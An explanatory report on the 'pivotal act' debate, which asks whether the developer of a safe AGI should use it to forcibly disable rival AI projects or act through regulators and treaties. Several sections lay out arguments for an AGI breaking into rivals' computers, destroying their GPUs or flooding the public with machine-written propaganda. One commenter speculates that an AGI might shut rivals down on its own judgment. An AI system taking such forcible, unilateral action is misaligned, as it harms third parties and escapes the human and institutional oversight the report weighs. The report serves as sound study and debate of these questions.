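# Must the Developer of a Safe AGI Stop Other AI Projects Itself, or Can It Act Through Institutions?

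## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and several companies are trying to build one. For about a decade, writers on AI safety have argued over what the first group to succeed should do about the groups still trying, assuming its own system is safe but a later one may not be.

Suppose a company has built an AGI that follows instructions, shows no sign of harmful aims of its own, and has passed every test its engineers could devise. Two other companies are a few months behind, and the first company believes that both are careless. Its directors could tell the AGI to break into the other companies' computers and disable them, which might take only a day. They could take their evidence to the government, a court, or the chipmakers who supply the two companies. They could press several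 governments for a treaty. They could also leave the rivals alone and have the AGI strengthen the world's defences. Most of these options take months and depend on persuading somebody. The break-in is quick, but it is a crime, and the directors would be ordering it because they believe that their own system is safe and that the others won't be, which nobody outside the company has checked.

In this report, the *developer* is the company with the safe AGI, and a *rival project* is any other group, private or state, that is building an AGI or could build one. *Direct action* means the developer uses its own AGI to shut rival projects down by force. The *institutional route* means stopping dangerous projects through law, regulators, markets or agreements between states, with the developer as one contributor.

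The researcher Andrew Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), counts a shutdown as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody is hurt. Wiping a competitor's data is forcible by this definition, and so is using a flood of machine-written media campaigns to get the competitor lawfully closed. A developer that shows a regulator true evidence about a rival is therefore acting through institutions. But if its AGI manufactures the public outrage that the regulator responds to, the developer has taken direct action, even though the regulator orders the closure.

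### Why a rival's AGI would be everyone's problem

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In this debate, a *safe AGI* is one aligned well enough to take its developers' instructions without pursuing harmful aims of its own. This standard doesn't require the AGI to have good values or the instructions to be wise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety theorist whose writing shaped much of the debate, accepts an even lower standard. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that completed one decisive piece of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who got the risk of total extinction below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort. Even so, "safe" in this literature can allow far more risk than it does in aviation.

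*AGI Ruin* argues that the damage from a rival's AGI would spread beyond its customers, unlike the harm from an ordinary bad product, which the courts could handle. Such a system would not be limited to human skill. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. A system far more capable than its makers could use an ordinary internet connection to obtain equipment and unwitting human help until it no longer depended on anything they controlled. A fatal error with such a system would leave nobody alive to learn from it and try again.

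The Go example supports only part of this argument. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself as often as it likes, which is often not true of real-world problems. AlphaZero is good evidence that machines can surpass human ability, but much weaker evidence about how quickly one could outmanoeuvre governments. Still, both sides of this debate accept the danger. Critch, who rejects direct action, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction without very careful alignment, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one will probably produce an unsafe AGI eventually.

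*Compute* means the specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. Rivals can copy published algorithms, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, buy, house and power. People on both sides of the debate therefore often discuss compute, either as a target for an attacker to destroy or as something an inspector could count.

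*Lead time* is the interval between the first safe AGI and the first rival system able to cause a catastrophe. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mentions intervals ranging from six months to three years. He asserts these figures without deriving them, although a great deal depends on the lead time.

### From a decisive lead to the "pivotal act"

People considered whether one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest before they argued about whether it should attack the others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage." He asked whether the first project to build a machine well beyond human ability would gain such a lead, and whether it would use it to suppress competitors. Bostrom was mainly asking what might happen, and Yudkowsky, with the term *pivotal act*, shifted the question to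 what a well-meaning project should plan to do.

Yudkowsky published his definition in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later forum post on the term's history, dates its wider spread to 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, released a series of conversations on AI risk. The post suggests that most people probably picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

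Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The extreme time scale is meant to stop people from stretching the term. For example, a researcher seeking a grant for a paper on robotic cars and unemployed truckers might argue that the paper bears on human survival. Unemployment could slow economic growth, the argument goes, slow growth could make countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. The definition excludes such work because adding a little to a large pool of good influences is not pivotal.

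A card game on the same page illustrates the threshold. Someone deals from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces represent superintelligences, red for the good outcome and black for the ruinous one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

"Pivotal" at first described large disasters as well as large successes. This left researchers without a precise word for actions that bring about a win, so by late 2021 they had narrowed the term to good events that secure a win or drastically raise the odds of one. Arbital now uses "existential catastrophe" for the disasters.

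Attacking rival projects is only one kind of pivotal act, and the page gives far more space to an example that involves no attack. A limited AGI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each of them then has about 27 years to work on alignment for every calendar day, while their competitors work at normal speed. The act counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail, because it replaces rushed work with unrushed work and because the uploaded researchers wouldn't exist without it. Other candidates include raising human intelligence well above its present best, and preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising, even if only temporarily, with acceptable collateral damage.

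Arbital also lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, but only as a borderline case, alongside a gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of 120. It gives no reason for the placement. The placement matters here because governments that fully pursued the institutional route would end up with roughly that, a strong monitoring regime. By the card test, such a regime should surely qualify if it reliably kept black aces out of the deck, but not if it only slowed the dealing.

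Direct action does not easily pass the same test. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can be pivotal, but only alongside a second plan that turns the extra years into a lasting good outcome. A developer that destroys its rivals' chips delays them, but the rivals, or the states behind them, can start replacing the chips, so whether the attack was pivotal depends on what the developer does next.

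Another commenter there would drop the concept of a pivotal act because it pushes people towards single heroic actions. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading, and he expects most AI safety to come the same way. Someone replied that AGI is new in history, and that people can't tell from a rule of thumb about complex systems when they have reached an exception. Since that is true of every rule of thumb, a defender of pivotal acts still has to show that AGI is an exception.

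The dispute over attacking other AI projects took shape in the spring of 2022. Dozens of people had argued to Critch that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware, and at least a dozen of them were not joking. On 19 April he published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* in reply, arguing that having such a plan is itself harmful and that outsiders can help stop other projects. Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* on 5 June, claiming that while few groups have AGI, one of them must perform a pivotal act. His example, "burn all GPUs", made the claim notorious.

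Yudkowsky disowned the example in the same paragraph. He called it a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and said he had picked it because every real candidate was too far outside acceptable politics. On 17 June Critch replied with a second essay proposing the *pivotal process*, in which many institutions reach an equally decisive result through many acts. His April essay came out almost seven weeks before *AGI Ruin*, so it was not a reply to it.

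### Altman's three endgames

In 2022 Critch was comforted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. Four years later a version of it came up in a talk to OpenAI's staff as something to avoid. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026) reported in October that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the week before about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to 龙玥 (Long Yue), in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), other outlets based their accounts on that report, which relies on two unnamed people.

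One of the endgames is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that oversees the use of nuclear energy. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa* (2026) describes a body that would audit the most powerful systems before release and control compute use worldwide. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the leading laboratories into a joint project like CERN, the European physics centre that dozens of countries share. Under the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer builds an AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power from it, and uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs".

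Altman favoured the inspectorate. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames*, in The News International, quotes him as saying of the Eliezer plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He had included it only for completeness. He had expressed both preferences before. Long notes that in May 2023 Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for an IAEA-like body with powers to inspect, require audits, and track computing power and energy use. Infobae reports that in July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this brought some safety in the short term.

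The name "Eliezer plan" fits badly. Yudkowsky used burning GPUs as a measure of difficulty and said he did not advocate it. In Altman's version, the melting seems to be a figure of speech for the dominant company using its wealth to cut competitors off from chips. A company that only outbids everyone for chips may face a monopoly case, but it has not violated anyone's property rights or forcibly shut anyone down. The resemblance to direct action is that a single company decides which other projects may continue.

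Altman was not neutral about the options either. Some employees took the label as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, some of whose leaders have ties to Yudkowsky. Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground in the race, although the inspectorate and the merger would both need large-scale coordination between companies or governments. He said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for.

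### Where the two sides part

One side of the debate holds that the developer must use its own AGI to stop rival projects, because nobody else will. The other holds that the developer should offer its evidence and help to institutions that can stop them.

The disagreement is partly about how much time the developer has. A lead of five years is long enough to wait for a statute, but five months may be too short for a bill to get out of committee. The disagreement is also about what effects a plan to stop other projects has before anyone carries it out. Critch expects competitors who learn of the plan to race harder and take more risks. If they are already racing as hard as they can, the plan does less harm than he thinks.

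They also disagree about trust. An AGI that only appeared safe might pass every test the directors set, and they would then be using it to attack other companies' machines. Everyone else would have to trust both the system and the directors without having had a say in either.

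## The argument from a safe AGI to an attack on rivals, and its missing premises

Critch kept hearing the same argument for direct action. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* lays it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes a safe one but allows other AGI projects to keep running, one of those projects will probably, sooner or later, develop an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
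3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that find and destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch agrees with the first step and, after changing one word, with the second. He rejects the third and denies that the first two imply it. He is clearly right about the implication, because steps 1 and 2 are predictions, while step 3 is advice to one company to use one method. Someone could accept both predictions and still advise the company to take its evidence to a government, buy the rivals, or hand its AGI to an international agency.

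Critch would replace "group" with "the world", so that "the world allows" the other projects to keep running. The change matters because people can only allow what they could have prevented. The original wording therefore implies that the developer has the power to stop its rivals, and is partly to blame if it doesn't, before anyone has argued that the job belongs to it. Critch's wording leaves open who should act, but this is also a weakness. As a commenter on the post wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." No one runs the world and could take the advice on its behalf, so somebody still has to say who should act, and a defender of direct action will answer that every other candidate has turned the job down.

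Step 2 also gives no date for the danger. In Critch's report, one of the rivals will "likely eventually" build an unsafe AGI. If that means in twenty years, the first group has a reason to start drafting a treaty. The danger could justify an attack now only if it would arrive before slower remedies, such as a treaty, could take effect, and the first two steps don't show that it would.

### What a defender has to add

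To get from the predictions to the attack, a defender needs at least five more premises:

- Defences against the rivals' systems will fail, so somebody must stop the rivals from building them.
- Nobody except the developer can stop them in time.
- The developer is a fit party to do it.
- The developer has to use its AGI for the job, and cannot rely on evidence, money or some other technology.
- The attack is less dangerous than the alternatives.

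People in this debate often grant one of these premises and deny the next. For example, even if nobody else can stop the rivals, the developer may not be the right party to do it. A passenger may be the only person on a plane who can reach the controls, and still be more likely to crash it than the failing autopilot is.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a forum essay on when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary, concludes that somebody probably has to prevent dangerous systems from coming into existence, but allows that this could be a single project, a state or a coalition of states. Critch also separates whether someone should be able to stop dangerous AI from who that should be. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet or a country developing one recklessly, but he objects to AGI companies planning to build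 those weapons themselves.

The developer's fitness came up again in October 2022, when *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022) prompted an exchange between Rob Bensinger of MIRI and a forum user, aogara. Bensinger addressed the complaint that a developer has no business making enormous decisions for people who had no say in them. He replied that firefighters put out a fire before collecting everyone's opinion, and that preventing everyone's death is worth looking a little odd. He limited this argument to preventing extinction and did not extend it to curing cancer or ending hunger.

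Bensinger's comparison with firefighters is weaker than it looks. Firefighters may break down a door because a legislature gave them that power long before the fire, and a court can hear the owner's complaint afterwards. They can also see evidence that there is a fire. A developer that attacks its rivals has no such mandate and acts on a forecast. The example instead supports giving some public body emergency powers in advance, which is closer to Critch's position than to direct action.

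It is also unclear that the developer must use its AGI directly on other projects. Critch thinks it does not have to. Well before that point, he expects the company to have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted them. Bensinger, who has much less faith in outsiders, still lists three ways to keep dangerous AGI from spreading, and only one relies on an AGI. Governments could use today's technology to enforce a permanent worldwide ban on GPUs outside one central project. A developer could use early AGI. Or somebody could use another powerful technology, such as software copies of human brains. He thinks the ban is impossible and the other two are promising.

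One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* doubts that the developer would get to choose whether to stop its rivals. An AGI with a general disposition to avoid bad side effects might count the end of the world as a bad side effect and shut the rivals down, whatever its developer thought. A safe AGI in the sense used here waits for instructions, so the developer does choose, but a developer that builds the more independent kind would leave that decision to the AGI.

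The last premise, about relative danger, depends heavily on what happens after the attack. Another commenter there says he has never understood what the successful team is supposed to do after melting the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the team would need an AI that could defeat every army. The team would then have to govern, or persuade the existing governments to follow its programme.

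Another commenter suggested two ways round this, without claiming that either was realistic. The AGI could write propaganda that left governments friendly, or tiny machines that were very hard to eradicate could keep destroying GPUs. The first commenter thought that propaganda on that scale would amount to world government, and that engineers would find chips the machines did not recognise as GPUs.

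This is a serious problem for the argument, because a pivotal act was appealing on the grounds that a limited AGI, aligned well enough for one task, could do it. An AGI that has to defeat armies and then help run the world needs to be much better aligned. The developer may therefore have to solve most of the alignment problem before launching the attack that was supposed to buy time to solve it.

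Yudkowsky answers that the alternatives also involve force, which their advocates don't describe. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch gives the example of a good outcome in the form of an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch imagines several states and companies each building part of it. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would operate the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on a country that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that nobody can compare a vague proposal with a specific one.

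He is right to ask for the details, but his questions don't show that an immune system would be as dangerous as an attack. Critch prefers the immune system mainly because many institutions could install it piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once, and people could correct a piece that went wrong.

### A fallacy, or pessimism about institutions?

Critch attributes step 3 to a fallacious assumption that the AGI company has to do everything itself, when it could show its evidence to neutral outsiders and enlist their help. The commenter who asked for a plan disagreed, writing that most people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. In the commenter's view, they are much more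 pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, which is not a fallacy. The commenter nonetheless agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful.

Critch's own report supports the commenter. When he pressed the people who weren't joking, they told him, in his paraphrase, that AGI labs should use force "because otherwise it won't get done." Their reason is the missing premise about institutions, and someone who gives it has considered the institutional route and dismissed it.

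"Fallacy" fairly describes the three steps as stated, but not what many advocates believe, since they disagree with Critch mostly about how likely institutions are to act in time. The argument still doesn't hold, because the advocates in Critch's account treat the failure of institutions as obvious and offer no evidence for it. Even if institutions such as the United Nations were useless, that would establish only one of the five premises, and the developer's attack could still make things worse.

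John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, did offer evidence in a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, he wrote, and still had not banned it. He considered it a much easier case than AI because everyone knows what a plague looks like, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice, and because no huge industry profits from gain-of-function work. If governments can't manage this case, he asked, how would a company's demonstration lead them to manage AI?

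Another commenter answered that governments may respond differently to a threat against themselves, since an engineered virus endangers citizens more than the state. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would reveal a direct threat to the state, and states, like other agents, try to survive. About a year later, Wentworth still saw no ban on AI capabilities research and expected none, but he conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping such work and thought he should lose some credit as a forecaster.

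In his exchange with Bensinger, aogara cited successes to counter the failure. Only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, decades after the first bomb. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China on national security grounds. He expected strong government action on AI if a serious accident served as a warning, or if the leading people in machine learning and policy became convinced of the danger.

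None of these cases settles the question. Governments can ignore a danger after seeing it demonstrated, as they did with gain-of-function research. They can also restrict a technology they fear, as they did with nuclear weapons, but uranium is scarce and enrichment is slow and expensive, so they had time to act and materials they could track. The nuclear analogy holds for AI only as long as dangerous systems need large amounts of compute. Bensinger expects that eventually they won't, and that without intervention a person will be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer.

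If he is right about home computers, the three-step argument has a further difficulty, because destroying the hardware of a developer's two or three current rivals would not stop the millions of people who could start a project later. Bensinger sees this and asks for an indefinite halt to the spread of AGI. That would require permanent control over who can build one, which is far more than step 3 recommends.

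Another argument for pessimism starts with a team that finds it could build an AI capable of destroying every competing project. One commenter on Critch's post says the team should conclude that others are probably close behind and that existing regulation is inadequate, since it did not stop the team. A reply disputes the first conclusion. The AI might have spent a month finding a few flaws in widely used software, which would be impressive but would not show that anyone else was about to do the same. The second conclusion is also weak, because a regulator that let a careful project continue may have judged it correctly, and might still stop a careless one when shown the evidence.

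MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the pessimistic premise, now works on the institutional route. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's technical governance team, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available. This does not prove that MIRI has become optimistic, since people can propose a treaty without expecting states to sign it. But its staff evidently no longer think the idea is too hopeless to be worth drafting.

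### Could people live with rival AGIs?

Critch and his opponents both accept step 2. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked why. The commenter suggested that if the first AGI is safe, the leading project could make people harder to hurt, and the other projects could carry on.

The safe AGI could help directly, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses. It could deter attacks by announcing that it will shut down any AI that tries to harm large numbers of people. This threat breaks fewer norms than attacking a project that has harmed nobody. The AGI could also help rival parties trade and compromise, which would give them less to fight about. Meanwhile, the project's advantages in research and in the market would let its influence grow peacefully, perhaps faster than anyone else's. The commenter asked why Critch assumed both that attackers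 have such a large advantage and that deterrence and bargaining would fail to keep the peace.

The discussion then turned to extortion. A hostile AI can threaten people, and a safe AI may feel obliged to give in because it cares about them. The commenter doubted that this gave the hostile AI much of an advantage, since a safe AI could commit in advance to severe retaliation or to never giving in, which would leave the blackmailer little to gain. By the time somebody has built a safe AGI, people are probably also better than they are now at looking inside AI systems and catching a plot early.

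The commenter conceded that attackers often have the advantage, but thought that a leader with far more resources could still defend itself if that advantage was moderate. He then noticed what he called a major limitation of his own argument, which is that safety takes time and money. The first project might be safe and lead for a while, then fall behind competitors who skip the precautions. Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on how much caution slows the leader and on how many customers and backers prefer a cautious project. He did not know which effect would be larger.

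Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has developed this position more fully in what he calls the *deployment problem*. The problem is what a group should do when it is close to building very powerful AI but doesn't know how safe its system will be or how close others are. The group may cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or let someone more careless cause one by moving too slowly. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine is big enough to endanger all the runners.

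He imagines a leading company, Magma, and a monitoring body that could be anything from a private charity to a treaty agency. Before Magma has a safe system, it works on alignment, guards its models against theft, and tries to make deals or even merge with competitors so that nobody has to hurry. Once it has one, it puts the system to work in ways that make other people's unsafe systems less dangerous:

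- The AI finds and repairs security flaws that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit.
- It develops cheaper alignment methods, which Magma passes on to other companies, and which the monitoring body can then require.
- It competes for customers across the economy, so that an unsafe system has more trouble earning money and gaining allies.
- It looks for signs of misaligned systems at work and raises the alarm.

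Magma also keeps improving its own systems, so that the safe ones stay ahead. The monitoring body might limit access to Magma's products to countries that accept inspection. This would give governments a reason to cooperate even if they do not share Magma's fears.

Karnofsky acknowledges that these measures may not be enough. Alignment methods that work on one generation of systems may fail on the next. Careless projects may outspend careful ones. Attackers may have such an advantage that unsafe systems would do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. In those cases he would have the monitoring body urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattack and the threat of military action, and Magma could argue for this too. So he accepts that someone may have to stop the rivals by force, but he gives that job to governments,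 and only after defence has failed. His scenario assumes that Magma and the monitoring body mean well and trust each other, which probably makes it easier than the real situation would be.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* tries to specify when defence fails. According to the paper, a pre-emptive act is necessary if someone can cheaply or quietly develop a technology that powerful AI systems can fight with and that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side.

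The essay explains what it means to favour the more intelligent side by imagining two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150. The outcome depends on how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make up the difference. If a few would be enough, then humans and their safe AIs, who start with nearly all the world's resources, can hold off a somewhat smarter enemy. But even a small gap in intelligence could be fatal if no realistic number of drones would make up for it.

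A weapon's cost determines whether a ban on it can work. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are expensive and hard to hide, so states have managed to limit their spread. If someone could assemble a similarly powerful weapon for a few hundred dollars, inspectors would have nothing to look for.

The essay then argues that some such weapon is likely to exist, because attackers can choose how to attack. If defenders are secure against cyberattack, drones and propaganda but not against one kind of engineered organism, the attacker will use the organism, so the outcome of the conflict depends on the defenders' weakest point. New technology also overturns military advantages. Phalanxes gave way to mounted knights, and knights to longbows and firearms, over centuries. The essay predicts that with AI systems doing the engineering, the next reversal will come within months, so a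 defence that works now may soon fail.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it defend them, and that it may lack the resources. He concludes that the only workable answers may be extreme, such as preventing every AGI by force, building a massive defence system, or creating friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct or switch off. Since one of these answers is a defence system, someone can be very pessimistic about ordinary defence without concluding that a company should attack.

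History partly supports the other side. A reader of *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* objected that Russia could choose any line of attack against Ukraine and still failed to demolish it, and that German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping without winning the First World War. The essay answers that aggressors usually want to conquer their victims, which is harder than annihilating them, and that Russia's nuclear weapons would be enough to annihilate Ukraine. The reply is fair, but its example also shows deterrence at work, since Russia has had those weapons throughout the war and has not used them.

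A commenter on *The offense defense balance rarely changes* gives public-key encryption as an example of a technology that strongly favoured the defender. It lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to share a key. Experts widely assumed this was impossible until researchers invented it in the 1970s, and online commerce now depends on it. So attackers do not win every technical contest. But the commenter also notes that thieves may still get around the encryption through many other security mistakes, as we would expect from the many-to-one problem.

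Step 2 is therefore plausible but unproven. It requires at least one devastating line of attack that needs few resources and that a better-resourced defender cannot block, even as technology changes. Given enough time and enough reckless projects, somebody might well find one. But nobody in this exchange has shown that the first few rivals will have one as soon as they have an AGI.

This leaves room for a policy between attacking every rival at once and waiting for a hostile AGI to strike. A reader of *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* suggests intervening once a system is clearly hostile but before it has the resources to do much harm. aogara similarly writes that governments and large companies, with their stronger AIs, could contain a dangerous system by denying it resources and exposing its plans. He adds that if a single lab were about to produce an AGI able to destroy the world,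 he would be much more open to a dramatic act. The policy works only if a hostile AGI can be recognised while it is still weak, so it would fail against one that hid its aims until it was strong. Attacking every rival avoids this difficulty, but most of the projects destroyed might never have produced a hostile system.

### An illustrative calculation

Wentworth also objected that Critch's post lists the problems with aiming for a unilateral act but never compares them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. He believed that a developer acting alone is "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others react. Critch answered that Wentworth was looking at the act and ignoring the harm that the intention does before the act. A third commenter thought both were partly right and wanted somebody to do the mathematics.

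A simple version needs four probabilities. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the rivals continue, and *q* the chance that institutions stop them in time. Let *s* be the chance that an attack stops the rivals for good, and *f* the chance that the attack itself causes a catastrophe, through a war or because the AGI was not safe after all.

If the developer relies on institutions, a catastrophe happens only if they fail to stop the rivals (probability 1 − *q*) and the rivals then cause one (probability *r*). The remaining risk is *r*(1 − *q*). If the developer attacks, the attack may itself be a catastrophe (probability *f*). If it isn't, it may still fail to stop the rivals (probability 1 − *s*), who may then cause one later (probability *r*). The remaining risk is *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)*r*.

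The numbers that follow are invented to show how the comparison works, and are not estimates. Take *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, which is generous to the attacker on both counts. With *f* = 0.2, an attack leaves a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.264. Institutions leave less than that only if *q* is above 0.67. The threshold depends strongly on *f*:

| Chance that the attack itself causes catastrophe (*f*) | Risk that remains after an attack | Institutions do better if *q* exceeds |
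|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.264 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | about 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.724 | about 0.10 |

When the attack carries no danger of its own, the threshold equals *s*, and the choice depends only on which route is more likely to succeed, which is the comparison Wentworth makes. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success and institutions are at least two orders of magnitude less likely to succeed, *q* is below 0.01. The developer should then attack at almost any value of *f* up to 0.78, the point at which attacking becomes as dangerous as leaving the rivals alone. The same holds in a thought experiment from the comments, where a second project with a failed alignment scheme is one day behind. In that case *q* is practically zero, because no legislature acts in a day.

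With longer lead times, *f* matters as much as *q*, and the party estimating it has an interest in the answer. The commenter who reasoned from the team's own position treats this as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the risk that the team's own AI is unsafe with the risk of waiting. He asks whether there is any reason to think teams would be systematically biased. Karnofsky gives one reason, that any group is naturally inclined to believe the world is better off if it acts first. Such a bias can do great harm. Suppose institutions have an even chance of success, so that relying on them leaves a risk of 0.4. A team that puts *f* at 0.2 will attack, expecting to reduce the risk to 0.264. If *f* is actually 0.5, the attack leaves a risk of 0.54.

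Better defences, such as patched software and new vaccines, also lower the threshold that institutions have to meet, though they may not make rivals harmless. If they cut *r* from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold at *f* = 0.2 falls from 0.67 to 0.42, even if the attacking developer has the same defences.

The calculation treats the two routes as a single choice, although the developer could try institutions first and attack only if they fail. With *q* at only 0.3 and *f* at 0.2, that sequence leaves a risk of 0.7 × 0.264, or about 0.18, compared with 0.264 for an immediate attack. A rival might cause the catastrophe in the meantime, but in this example waiting is still better unless the chance of that is above roughly 10 per cent. The comparison also assumes that the attack remains possible. A developer that takes its evidence to a government reveals that it has an AGI, and the government may take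 the AGI away or the rivals may hide their chips. To justify skipping institutions altogether, a defender of direct action has to argue that one of these dangers is large.

The calculation also treats *r* as independent of the developer's plans, although Critch expects a known plan of attack to make competitors hurry and take more risks. Raising *r* from 0.8 to 1 increases the calculated risk after an attack only from 0.264 to 0.28, because a successful attack removes the rivals however reckless they have become. The harm falls mainly on a developer that prepares an attack but then relies on institutions, and on everyone if the hurry means that the first AGI is unsafe.

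## The case that the developer must act directly

Yudkowsky, Bensinger, and Nate Soares, all associated with MIRI, make the fullest argument for direct action. (Soares wrote the 2022 post on what "safe" means, under the name So8res.) They argue for a pivotal act, which need not be an attack, but they give reasons to think that nobody else will stop the rivals in time and that doing so requires an AGI. The three-step argument leaves out both premises. They say much less about whether the developer is fit to do it.

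### From one rival to all of them

The argument begins with the spread of know-how. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing the results, so weaker and weaker groups can build what only the leader could before. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* predicts, without deriving either number, that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

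He argues that if the most powerful groups all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the danger, because smaller groups would catch up. He allows one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In 2022 he thought the world was nowhere near such a halt, because people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety ran some of the largest laboratories.

The next step in the argument is that a single unsafe system is enough to kill everyone, so winning most of the market doesn't remove the danger. A project that nobody has persuaded or outcompeted can still build such a system. Yudkowsky's usual example is Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta. Even if the developer stopped that laboratory, an open-source group could destroy the world a year later. The developer therefore needs a method that stops every possible builder, including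 people who haven't started yet.

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the argument in a long written dialogue with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was. Yudkowsky claimed that somebody must do something that keeps the world from being destroyed in "3 months or 2 years", when too many groups have AGI code that becomes lethal once they turn up its power. He argued that if people could do this without an AGI, they could do it today, and he knew of nothing they could do today that would work. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah reduced the argument to two possibilities: either somebody destroys the world with AGI, or somebody uses AGI for a pivotal act first.

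Bensinger describes the goal as ending the period in which random people might suddenly kill everyone, whether with AGI or with biological weapons. He expects AGI to bring the power to save the world and the power to destroy it at the same time, but perhaps not the ability to align the AGI. He says a pivotal act is probably necessary, but that doesn't make it likely to happen.

The deadline is the weakest part of this argument. One reader of the dialogue objected that "3 months or 2 years" already assumes a particular view of how suddenly AGI will become dangerous. If the danger instead grows gradually with compute, then for some time only groups with very large data centres could cause a catastrophe, and those groups are few and easy to find. Know-how would still spread eventually, but it doesn't follow that a developer has only months to act.

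### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning ways to stop every other AI project using an AI too limited to be dangerous. If he is right, a cautious developer can't avoid the problem by building such a limited AI.

Yudkowsky presents a dilemma about any act that would prevent every other AGI project from succeeding. If people can already do it, they have no reason to wait for an AI. If they can't, it is because they face opponents about as capable as themselves who don't want to be stopped. The AI would then have to find something its makers could not, and an AI that can do that is no longer safe just because it is weak. A sponge is perfectly safe, he notes, but owning one wouldn't stop Facebook from building AGI. He compares running an AI that could to running a nuclear reactor core, which avoids a meltdown only while people actively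 maintain the design features that prevent it.

He makes the same complaint about milder proposals, such as having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. That might improve public debate, but it wouldn't stop the other laboratories.

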